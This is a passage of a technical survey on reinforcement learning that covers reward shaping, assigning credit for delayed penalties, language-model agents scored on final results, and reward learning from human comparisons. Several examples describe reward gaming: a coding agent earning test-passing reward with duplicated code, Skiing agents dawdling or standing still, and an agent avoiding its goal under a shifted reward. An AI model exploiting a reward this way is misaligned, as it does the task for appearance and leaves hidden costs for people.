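Most early tests of potential-based shaping used small grids or simple mechanical systems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested it on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot that had to learn to run and turn at commanded speeds. The basic reward covered both tasks and included penalties for jerky movement, high torque and falling. They then added three terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. In the direct version, the agent received these terms at every step according to how good its posture was, while in the potential-based version it received only the changes in those terms.

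The experiment compared potential-based shaping, direct shaping and the basic reward alone, with ten training runs of each, all scored on the basic reward. Final performance was similar. Agents trained with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, and their results varied less from run to run, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward alone.

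The larger difference appeared when they varied the weight of each posture term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Potential-based shaping performed much the same across the range. With direct shaping, high weights led the agent to prioritise posture over running, and rewarding an upright body was especially harmful because a running robot has to lean and sway. Even at the tuned weights, the directly shaped robot held its body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the robot trained with potential-based shaping held its body at 0.639 metres.

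Agents trained on the basic reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. In theory, potential-based shaping should not affect the final gait, but training evidently stops short of the best policy, so shaping still influences which policy the agent learns.

The experiment also departed from the theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that the usual form made learning unstable, so they left $\gamma$ out of the extra reward while the agent went on discounting at 0.99. With the usual form, an agent that simply holds a good posture loses $(1-\gamma)\Phi$ on every step. Without the $\gamma$, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

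$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

Apart from the constant, this is a direct bonus of one hundredth of $\Phi$ for each state the agent reaches. It can therefore change the best policy, though far less than a full-size direct bonus would. The result is good evidence that the potential-based form is easier to tune, but it provides little evidence about late costs, because the rewards in this task come soon after the movements that earn them.

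Jeon and colleagues also describe an earlier robot experiment by Tyler Westenbroek and others, in which the mismatch between the two discount factors was much larger. That team shaped the reward with a value function from simulation, then trained on the physical system with a discount factor of zero. The agent maximized only its immediate reward, but the shaping added an estimate of later rewards to it. When the value function was too inaccurate, the team had to raise the discount factor.

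### Activity prompts with a delayed burden

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies shaping to a real late cost. It describes an agent designed for ADAPT, a nine-month trial with heart patients in rehabilitation that is planned to begin in autumn 2026. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, the agent decides whether a phone app should suggest physical activity. The agent is meant to improve how people feel about being active, which a weekly survey measures on a scale from 1 to 7.

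A suggestion can get someone moving within the week, but too many suggestions, or badly timed ones, can make the app seem less useful. According to the causal model behind the design, that burden first affects how much people use the app, then how useful they find it the following week, and then how they feel about exercise a week after that. The harm from a suggestion therefore arrives at least a week later than its benefit.

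The potential is the estimated usefulness of the app to that person, $\hat e_w$ in week $w$. With $\hat b_{w+1}$ for the estimated survey score at the end of the week, the shaped weekly reward is

$$\hat b_{w+1} + \gamma\hat e_{w+1} - \hat e_w.$$

A week of prompts that puts someone off the app thus lowers the reward for that week, before the person's feelings about exercise have had time to change. Liu and colleagues estimate usefulness mainly from engagement, measured by whether people complete the daily check-in, open the app and wear their activity tracker. People's weekly ratings of the app received a weight of zero because the other signals already carried that information.

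Before the trial, the researchers compared several designs in a simulator built from the records of 28 people in an earlier study. Each of 200 runs simulated 75 people for 36 weeks. The simulator had three versions, in which well-chosen prompts could have a weak, medium or strong effect. The researchers judged the designs by the sum of the weekly survey scores.

In every version, neither shaping alone nor the same learner without shaping did better than sending prompts at random half the time. A weekly discount factor of 0.5 did worse than 0.9, since it gives little weight to anything more than two weeks away. The only design that beat random prompting combined shaping with a learned rule for dividing each week's reward among its 12 decisions. The gain was small in the weak and medium versions and clear in the strong one.

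Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of shaping alone to the form of the weekly reward. Shaping signals the burden a week earlier, but the agent still receives one number for 12 decisions and can't tell which prompts were bad. In the machine example, the penalty fell on the same step as the hard run. Here the potential changes only once a week, so the agent must still do much of the work of tracing the burden to individual prompts.

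Liu and colleagues chose the combined design for the trial, but their simulations did not test the division of rewards without shaping, so it is unclear whether shaping contributes anything to the design. The pattern of gains also suggests that the agent learned more about benefits than about burdens. In the strong version, which amplified the immediate benefits of a prompt, the agent moved some prompts from the afternoon to the morning without sending noticeably fewer. In the weak version, which increased the delayed burden, the best design gained little.

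## Tracing a late penalty to the action that caused it

An agent can fail to learn from a late cost if it cannot trace the cost to the action that caused it, even when the cost is included in the reward and falls well within the agent's horizon. The agent that sent activity prompts had this problem because it received only one weekly number for 12 decisions. The two standard ways of learning from delayed rewards both slow down as the delay grows, though for different reasons.

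### How news of a penalty travels back

Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects each estimate with the help of the next one. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives the reward $r$, the learner makes the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\bigl[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Q-learning applies the same idea to pairs of states and actions. A penalty at first lowers only the estimate for the state just before it. On the next pass that lower estimate pulls down the one before, and so on back towards the cause.

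Suppose each training episode has one hard run followed by a penalty ten steps later, with $\gamma = 1$ and a step size of 0.1. After 20 episodes, the learner has picked up 88% of the run's gain of 2. The penalty first affects the estimate for the hard run in episode 11, by a hundred-billionth of the penalty's size, and the estimate turns negative only in episode 99. With a delay of 50 steps, the estimate takes about 490 episodes to turn negative. If the learner instead averages all its past targets, its step size shrinks with experience, and each extra step of delay multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 2.7. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of TD updates can grow exponentially with the delay.

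Many TD learners speed up learning with an eligibility trace, which passes part of each prediction error directly back to earlier steps. At a common setting, the trace keeps 90% of its strength from one step to the next, so about 35% of the error reaches an action ten steps back, but only 0.5% reaches one fifty steps back.

Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends and credits each action with the whole return that followed it. The penalty doesn't have to be passed back through the intervening steps, so the delay itself does no harm, but the return also includes the results of everything else the agent did. Suppose a shift has 30 runs and lasts until every penalty has arrived, and after the first run the machine runs hard half the time at random. A hard first run lowers the return by 3, while the other 29 runs make the return vary with a standard deviation of about 8. The learner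 needs about 58 shifts with a hard first run and 58 without one before the difference is twice its standard error. With 1,000 runs to a shift, it needs about 2,000 of each.

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, give a general version of this calculation for methods that follow a policy gradient. Their tasks have three phases. The agent does something that matters later, then spends a long time on unrelated work with rewards of its own, and finally meets the consequence. If $\Delta\theta$ is one update to the policy, the ratio of signal to noise in what the agent learns about the opening phase is roughly

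$$\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Var}\bigl[\sum_{\text{middle}} r_t\bigr]\,C(\theta) + \operatorname{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no middle phase}]},$$

where $C(\theta)$ does not depend on the rewards. Once the middle phase dominates, doubling the variance of its rewards halves the ratio, and the learner needs twice as much data to make up for it. Discounting removes much of this noise, but it does so by giving less weight to late rewards, the late penalty among them.

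### Moving the penalty to where the forecast changes

RUDDER, the method that gives Arjona-Medina's paper its title, treats the problem as one of forecasting. It works as follows.

1. The agent plays complete episodes, and the learner stores those whose returns surprised it so that it can study them more often.
2. An LSTM, a neural network with a memory, learns to predict the return of the whole episode at every step, from what has happened so far.
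3. The change in the prediction from one step to the next becomes the new reward, $\tilde r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$.
4. Any error left in the last prediction becomes one extra reward at the end, so the episode's total stays the same.
5. An ordinary learner trains on the new rewards.

In the shift described above, a perfect forecast includes an average loss of 1.5 for each remaining run, relative to a gentle one. A hard run makes that loss a certain 3, so the forecast falls by 1.5. A gentle run makes it 0, so the forecast rises by 1.5. When the bill arrives, the forecast doesn't change because it already includes the bill. Apart from a constant on the first step, the new rewards equal these changes in the forecast, so even the crude learner that compares actions by their same-step reward would find the true difference of 3 between a hard run and a gentle one.

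With a perfect forecaster, the expected new reward is the difference between successive action values,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_t] = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

and nothing the agent does changes the new rewards it can expect later. Real forecasts are worse than this. But every episode keeps its undiscounted total, so the best policy without discounting stays the same however bad the forecasts are. A learner that looks only at the immediate new reward gives up this protection, because it relies on the forecast having moved at the right step. If the learner discounts, the redistribution changes its objective. It moves the bill to the step of the hard run, where it counts in full, and a hard run is worth −3 at any delay.

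The choice of network matters because when forecast errors vary from one step to the next, they become rewards for actions that did nothing. This happens with an ordinary network, which makes a separate forecast from each state. An LSTM carries its memory from step to step, so neighbouring predictions tend to share the same errors, which cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested the method on a task called The Choice, in which only the first action matters because it decides which half of a tree of states the agent enters. After that, the agent's path is random, and it receives everything it collects as one reward at the end. The average numbers of episodes needed to learn the better first action were as follows:

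| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

At a delay of 50, RUDDER needed 3,884 episodes and Monte Carlo needed 73,243. Q-learning needed 466,531 at a delay of only 40. Over this range, RUDDER's learning time barely grew. The other methods' learning times grew only somewhat faster than the delay itself, although the paper describes RUDDER's advantage as exponential in the delay.

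In another of their tasks, Trace-Back, the immediate reward favors the wrong actions, as it does for the machine. The right pair of opening moves gives a reward of −50 at once and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 at once and nothing later. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER learned this in about 1,100 episodes. Q-learning with traces took 187,000, and standard potential-based shaping, with potentials built from RUDDER's forecasts, took 170,000 to 190,000. Arjona-Medina and colleagues left Monte Carlo out of this comparison because it does not pass information back between states, though they note that it can solve the task very quickly. The result therefore shows RUDDER's advantage over methods that pass information back step by step, in a task where little else affects the return.

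The benefit was smaller on real games. PPO with RUDDER had a higher final score than PPO alone in 29 of 52 Atari games and a lower one in 23, with the clearest gains in games where the reward comes late. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that RUDDER has trouble with very long sequences and may not help when rewards are prompt.

### Linking distant moments directly

Temporal value transport, the method that Hung and colleagues propose, uses the agent's own memory to decide where credit should go. The agent stores a summary of every step. When it later estimates a value, it looks up the stored steps that help with the estimate. If the look-up at step $t'$ is strong enough, the learner goes back to the steps it drew on and changes their rewards:

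$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \kappa\, w_{t'}[t]\,\hat V_{t'+1}.$$

Here $w_{t'}[t]$ is the share of attention given to step $t$, $\hat V_{t'+1}$ is the estimated value just after the look-up, and $\kappa$ is a weight slightly below 1. Only steps further back than the effective horizon receive any credit this way, since ordinary learning covers more recent steps.

In the Key-to-Door task, an agent can pick up a key that brings no reward, then collects apples in another room, and at the end can open a door if it has the key. To estimate the value of standing at the door, the agent has to recall whether it took the key. Value transport uses that recall to send value back to the moment when the agent took the key. The agent with value transport learned to pick up the key, while agents without it did not do so reliably. In the first phase, the return used to train this agent had nearly a hundred times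 less variance than the full undiscounted return did.

A variant of the task is closer to a late penalty because every outcome is a loss. The agent finds a red key and a blue key, and later loses 1 if it took the red key, 10 if it took the blue one and 20 if it took neither. The method learned this variant too, so it can teach an agent to avoid a larger loss much later.

Its weakness is that it transports the whole predicted value, including the part the remembered action did not affect. Suppose a gentle run of the machine earns 10 and $\gamma = 0.96$. The value of running gently is then 250, and one unpaid bill lowers it by at most 5. If the agent recalls a hard run because it helps to predict that bill, the learner gives the hard run a large bonus instead of a penalty, and only an equally strong recall of gentle runs would correct the comparison. Hung and colleagues also warn that look-ups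 can send value back where no long-range credit is needed. On a set of ordinary tasks, the agent usually performed as well with their method as without it, and slightly worse on one.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, estimate each earlier state's own share instead. Their method fits a model that explains the reward at step $t$ as a sum of contributions from the past:

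$$r_t \approx m(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k) + b(s_t).$$

The function $b$ covers what the present state explains by itself. The contribution $c(s_k)$ is what an earlier state adds, and the gate $m(s_t)$, between 0 and 1, picks out the moments when the past matters. Because $c$ needs only the state itself, the learner can calculate it as soon as the agent gets there, long before the reward arrives. This is the synthetic return, and the agent trains on

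$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\,c(s_t) + \beta\,r_t,$$

with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that the designer sets.

A synthetic return does not shrink with the delay, so it can also make up for a short horizon. The drawback is that penalties within the horizon count twice if $\beta$ is not zero. Suppose the machine's bill were only 1.5, so that a hard run was worth an extra 0.5 to its owners. With both weights at 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of ten steps, the agent would calculate that extra value as −0.86 and reject the hard run.

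The gate also relies on past states contributing to a single later moment, such as one overhaul bill at the end of a shift. If a separate bill arrives on every step, the gate cannot pick out the run from ten steps ago, because the sum includes all past runs.

Raposo and colleagues tested synthetic returns on a version of Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls. Each episode has 20 balls, and the agent learns only at the end how many it caught. IMPALA, a standard agent, averaged 13 out of 20 after 200 million steps. With synthetic returns, it caught all 20 after 60 million. The synthetic return jumped at each catch and dipped slightly at each miss. IMPALA alone did best with a discount factor of 0.99, while the version with synthetic returns worked with 0.9, an effective horizon of ten steps.

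### Atari Skiing

Skiing, a game for the Atari 2600, has the same problem with a much longer delay. The player has to get down a slope quickly and pass through gates marked by pairs of flags. Each step adds a little time and each missed gate adds five seconds, but the game applies the gate penalties only at the finish. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021) reports that a nearly perfect run takes about 500 steps and a random one about 1,300. The small penalty for missing a gate near the top therefore arrives hundreds of steps after the mistake.

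Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, built the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. To handle long delays, they made learning more stable, trained the network on stretches of experience twice as long, and let the agent choose among discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. They did not use a special method to trace rewards or penalties back to actions. On Skiing, the agent's best run needed 43.5 billion steps to reach human level.

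Raposo and colleagues reached that level in under 1.5 billion steps, which they put at 25 times fewer. They set $\beta$ to zero, so their agent trained only on synthetic returns, not on the game's own rewards. The same agent without synthetic returns failed to learn. Both step counts come from the best runs, and results with synthetic returns varied considerably across runs and settings.

Wang and Ueda did better than Agent57 on Skiing without a tracing method, using less than 0.1% of its computation, although the evidence above suggests that tracing is the main difficulty. They started from the deep Q-network (DQN), which runs Q-learning with a neural network and tends to become unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A DQN measures its error against a frozen older copy of itself. Their version, C-DQN, also measures the error against the current network and trains on the larger of the two errors,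 which stops the training loss from rising each time the learner refreshes the copy. That let them train with $\gamma$ at about $1 - 1/5000$, or 0.9998. C-DQN scored −3,697, against −4,203 for Agent57 and −4,337 for an average human player.

Wang and Ueda acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they adjusted their settings to get a high $\gamma$ on this game while Agent57 had to find its own. They estimate that effective learning requires a $\gamma$ of at least about $1 - 1/500$, since the penalty may be 500 steps away. They went well above that minimum because a short horizon also gives the agent an incentive to waste time.

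The temptation is easy to calculate. The game runs at 60 frames a second and the agent acts once every four frames, so a five-second penalty equals 75 steps of lost time. If $n$ steps remain and the missed gates will cost $P$ steps' worth of time, the discounted loss is

$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n P = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n\left(P - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

When $P$ is larger than the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, the loss shrinks as $n$ grows, so the agent gains by delaying the finish. Slower runs then move the penalty even further from the gate that caused it. Wang and Ueda mention runs of about 4,500 steps when the player slows down a lot.

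| γ | Weight of a penalty 500 steps away | What a gate missed at the top counts for, in steps | Missed gates at which dawdling pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.998 | 0.37 | 28 | 7 |
| 0.9998 | 0.90 | 68 | 67 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, which many agents use, the discounted penalty for missing a gate at the top is smaller than the penalty for one step of delay. Tracing that discounted penalty accurately would therefore not have made such an agent steer for the gates. Synthetic returns could work because they do not discount the penalty.

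A long horizon was not enough either, because the learner also had to stay stable with it. With the usual DQN loss and otherwise the same settings, Wang and Ueda's agent scored −29,751, roughly the time penalty for one of those 4,500-step runs.

Skiing also suits a long horizon unusually well, because little happens between a missed gate and the finish except a steady loss of time. In experiments by Hung and colleagues, the agent had more to do in between. It had to look for a coloured square at the start, then collected apples for 30 seconds, and finally had to choose the matching square. Without rewards for the apples, agents with $\gamma$ close to 1 solved the task. With one point for each apple, an agent with $\gamma = 0.998$ learned slowly. With five points for each, every agent without value transport failed to learn to look for the square.

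A designer whose agent ignores a late penalty could start by raising the discount factor $\gamma$, using a learner that still works at the higher value, and turn to a tracing method if the rewards between the action and the penalty vary too much. The machine's rewards vary this much if it alternates between running hard and running gently.

Designers can also avoid the delay by rewarding good skiing as it happens. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, much as a hungry agent had stayed at the water. When they also rewarded speed, the agent reached human scores. Without the extra rewards, their agents did worse than random play. The fix worked because someone watching could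 immediately see that the skier was standing still and correct the reward. If a bonus leads an agent to wear out a machine, the damage isn't visible so early.

### Language-model agents scored on the final result

A language model agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task and receive one score at the end. If training spreads that score over all the steps, it reinforces useless steps in successful attempts and discourages good steps in failed ones, as Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*. A late cost makes this problem harder, since the harmful step may be the one that looked most productive.

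One remedy is a step-level critic, a second model that estimates at each step how well the attempt will turn out. The credit for a step is the rise or fall in that estimate, much as in RUDDER. Huo and colleagues object that designers usually have to train such a critic from scratch for each environment, and that the critic's estimates limit how well the agent can learn to act.

They take their step-level signals from the environment's replies instead. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, a reply such as "Nothing happens" scores −1 and one that reports an opened drawer or a picked-up object scores +1. A second signal turns negative when the last few replies contain no success. The learner adds the two with weights to get a credit $C_t$ and multiplies the return for the step, $R_t$, by a factor that it keeps within fixed limits:

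$$\tilde R_t = \operatorname{clip}(1 + \lambda C_t,\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max})\; R_t.$$

They call the method EFCA. The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Where the credit for a step comes from | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | a learned critic | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| GRPO | the final score, compared with other attempts at the task | 77.9% | 71.4% |
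| GiGPO | the final score, with comparisons between similar steps | 90.9% | 73.8% |
| EFCA | the final score, adjusted by the environment's replies | 95.3% | 75.9% |

Any method that distinguishes between steps gets most of the improvement over GRPO. Using the environment's replies adds a few more points, but on WebShop, a simulated online shop, a rival method called GraphGPO did better still, with 78.7%. Because of the multiplication, the method also can't credit the good steps in a failed attempt with a return of zero, whatever the replies were.

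This kind of signal could make matters worse when penalties arrive late. Running the machine hard raises output at once, and the method would respond to that good feedback by strengthening the credit for the hard run, because the recent feedback doesn't include the later penalty.

Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) work backwards from the outcome in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*. They give a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the record of an attempt and ask it to identify the earlier events that explain each result and give each event a weight. A simple program then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights, and can repeat the procedure for those events. The total reward stays the same.

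The main test uses Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The researchers withheld all rewards for these achievements until the end of the episode. In one episode, the final reward of 4 combined 0.5 for collecting wood, 1.5 for making a wooden sword and 2 for collecting stone. The explanations assigned this reward to those three achievements and then, at the next level down, partly to the steps that made them possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe.

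The training runs compared redistribution by explanation with PPO and with LaRe, which uses a language model to design a representation of the reward and then learns from data how that representation relates to the final score. PPO stayed close to random play throughout. Redistribution by explanation and LaRe scored about the same in episodes of up to 150 steps, but at 1,000 steps redistribution by explanation scored about twice as much. These runs moved the reward only one level back, so the gain did not depend on the longer chains of explanation.

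In principle, the method suits late penalties well. It would assign the full penalty for the machine's failure to the hard run that caused it, so discounting would no longer shrink it. But the method depends on what the language model already knows. A model trained on text about crafting games can infer that a player needs a pickaxe before mining stone. It has much less information about an unfamiliar machine whose gearbox fails for reasons nobody has written down.

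Corcoll and colleagues also trained a recommender for a streaming service, where a suggestion may affect a listener's habits for weeks. They scored each recommendation by the number of later events that a language model linked to it, then tested the system against a log of past recommendations. After training, the system matched the logged recommendation 3.75 times as often as before, and matched logged recommendations that were followed by another stream 3.86 times as often. The ratio of these figures suggests that the recommendations it matched were only about 3% more likely to be followed by another stream than those it matched before training. The test therefore gives little evidence that the system learned to pick recommendations with better long-term effects.

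### Correlation and cause

All these methods look for earlier events that help predict or explain a later reward, but those events may not have caused it. Suppose hot weather leads to more breakdowns and also raises demand, so operators run the machine hard on hot days. A forecaster without temperature data will lower its forecast whenever the machine runs hard, even if heat causes all the damage. The agent then learns to run the machine gently, giving up 2 in reward on every run without preventing any breakdowns.

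Random exploration protects against this mistake. If the agent sometimes chooses between hard and gentle at random, hot days are equally common under both choices, and the difference in later bills shows the effect of the choice itself. A learner that works from a fixed record of past behaviour lacks this protection unless the record includes the temperature.

Credit can also go to a sign of the damage rather than the action that caused it. If a warning light comes on five steps after a hard run and the forecaster has not learned to predict it, the forecast drops when the light comes on, and the blame goes to whatever the agent was doing at that moment. Similarly, the network can forecast the penalty from a wear gauge's last reading alone, without using the runs that produced it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away, and address it by giving the network the changes between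 successive steps, so that no single input contains the whole history. In the model of Raposo and colleagues, when several states predict the same reward, nothing determines which of them gets the credit.

### Costs outside the recorded episode

A tracing method needs the action and its penalty in the same record. The synthetic-returns model uses only states from the current episode. In its Atari experiments, RUDDER made its forecasts within segments of 500 frames. If the machine's shift ends before the penalty for running it hard appears, every method described here will score hard running as beneficial.

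When a coding agent's training reward depends on passing tests, a fix that copies a block of code into three places can earn the same reward as a clean one. Whoever next changes that code has to update every copy, perhaps months later and as part of a different task. The training record ends when the tests pass, so it contains no penalty that a better critic or a more careful explanation could trace to the copying.

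The designer could include the cost in the record by making each episode a series of changes to the same program and scoring the later changes too. The length of the series would then act as a horizon. If a shortcut saves 2 hours now and adds 1 hour to every later change, an episode with one later change still rewards the shortcut, but one with three penalises it. The agent would still learn only about the kinds of change the designer included.

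## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A person watching a recording of behaviour may foresee a cost, such as a repair bill, that arrives after the recording ends. Designers can use that knowledge by asking people which of two recordings they prefer and fitting a reward function to the answers. Whether the learned reward includes a late cost, and at which step, depends on what people consider when they choose.

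### Fitting a reward to choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical for large neural networks. Their agent trains on the current estimate of the reward, $\hat r$. Meanwhile, the system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A network then adjusts $\hat r$ to fit all the answers so far. If $R(A)$ is the sum of $\hat r$ over clip $A$, the probability that the person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

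$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 7 gives 99.9%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a tenth of the answers were random, because people make some mistakes even when the choice is clear.

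In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

The sum $R(A)$ is the clip's partial return. The formula uses only this sum, so it assumes that people compare only the reward inside each clip, and it leaves out a repair bill that arrives even one step after the clip ends. It also has no discounting, so a bill that arrives anywhere in the clip counts in full.

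### What people might be comparing

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt that people judge clips by their partial return. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, yet most people would probably prefer the second.

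They propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best behaviour, which they call its regret:

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t \in A}\bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr].$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the expected return from state $s_t$ if the agent acts optimally, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a_t$ first and acts optimally afterward. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is the best available.

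Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that people add what they expect to happen next. A clip that ends in state $s_T$ then has the score

$$R(A) + V(s_T),$$

called its bootstrapped return. The function $V$ expresses the person's own expectations, which may be wrong. In both accounts, the logistic formula still turns the difference in scores into a probability.

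The machine example shows how the accounts differ. Suppose each clip contains a single run, the person knows about repair bills, and nobody discounts the future. The scores below are relative to a gentle run with no bills outstanding.

| Clip | Partial return | Minus regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle run, no bills outstanding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard run, clip ends before its bill | 2 | −3 | −3 |
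| Gentle run, an old bill arrives | −5 | 0 | −5 |

People who go by partial return would prefer the hard run to the ordinary gentle one 88% of the time. People who go by regret or bootstrapped return would do so only 5% of the time. Regret and bootstrapped return lead to different preferences when the hard run is compared with the clip containing the old bill. Someone who goes by regret ignores the bill, because nothing the agent did in the clip caused it, and prefers that clip. Someone who goes by bootstrapped return prefers the hard run, because it scores −3 and the other clip scores −5.

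If the person has never heard of repair bills, the final states of the first two clips look equally good to them. The hard run's bootstrapped return is then 2, the same as its partial return.

### Experiments with people

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van lost \$1 for each ordinary move and \$2 on brick, could pick up coins worth \$1 each, and lost an extra \$1 at roadblocks. The game ended when the van reached its destination, which earned \$50, or hit a sheep, which cost \$50. Participants recruited online learned these rules and practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

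They measured how well each account predicted answers it had not been fitted to, using the average negative log probability given to the actual answer, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These scores correspond to a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual answer. Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, but much of what they chose remained unexplained.

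A second analysis looked only at pairs with the same difference in partial return, and people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. With small training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, rewards fitted by regret led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards fitted by partial return. Both methods did well with larger sets, but the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return method. Without those pairs, the partial-return method did worse than random driving.

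The experiment provides good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip when the consequences are easy to foresee. Participants could see the whole map and knew all the costs. The experiment provides little evidence about costs that people cannot predict. The researchers also did not test bootstrapped return as a separate explanation.

Marklund and Van Roy also cite a result from the 2017 experiments that is weaker evidence than it looks, because human foresight can't explain it. Agents trained on 1,400 answers per robot task did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, but the answers came from a program that compared the true rewards inside the clips. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. The racing game Enduro, from the same experiments, is a better example. Human judges tended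 to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent trained on their answers beat one trained on the game's score.

Designers can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game to test three ways of doing this:

- **Showing the score.** About 40 people in each group saw each clip's partial return, its regret or neither. Both kinds of information moved answers clearly towards the corresponding account.
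- **Training.** Groups of ten learned to calculate one of the two scores. This also worked for both accounts in the delivery game. When people moved on to a new game with a spaceship, training in partial return carried over but training in regret did not.
- **Changing the question.** Groups of nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", "Which path reflects better decision-making?" or the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" The first wording moved answers slightly towards partial return. The second had no statistically significant effect.

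People trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating in the new game, which may explain why the training didn't carry over. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers already matched regret more closely than the answers of people trained in partial return matched partial return.

Closer agreement with an account did not always produce a better reward. In the delivery game, answers from people trained in partial return led to comparatively poor learned rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, because answers based on it may not contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step does not change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can turn a cost of 1 per step into a gain of 1. An agent that should hurry to its goal could then avoid the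 goal forever.

### How a foreseen cost enters the learned reward

Most systems fit the reward as if people judged each segment of behavior by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. If people instead look ahead, the fitted reward for the steps they judge includes the late costs they foresee.

If people judge single runs of the machine by regret, the learned reward is −3 for a hard run and 0 for a gentle one, with nothing further when the bill arrives. The agent receives the full penalty for the damage immediately, so it runs the machine gently at any discount factor. Because the people anticipated the damage when they judged each run, the agent also doesn't have to trace the bill back to the run that caused it.

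Bootstrapped return gives a much worse result with the same learning method. A hard run again scores −3. But each later clip in which the bill is still outstanding ends in a state that the person values at −5, so that step also gets a learned reward of −5. With a delay of ten steps, the agent receives −3 for the hard run, −5 on each of the nine steps of waiting and −5 when the bill arrives. The total is −53, although the true loss is only 3. If the bill were only 1, a hard run would be worth 1 to the owners, but the learned rewards would total −9, so a far-sighted agent would avoid it.

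If people do not foresee the bill, the learned reward for a hard run is +2. If other clips show bills arriving and people judge those clips worse, the learned reward still includes −5 on the step when a bill arrives, as the true reward does. The agent then has to learn for itself that the hard run led to the bill. If no clip shows a bill arriving, the learned reward omits the bill entirely.

### Treating means as ends

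The same mistake can leave an agent stuck one step short of its goal, as in the example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that illustrated the danger of rewarding a resource. That example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise stays. Success takes the agent to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can remain or go on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, $M$, and the agent always returns from it to the common state.

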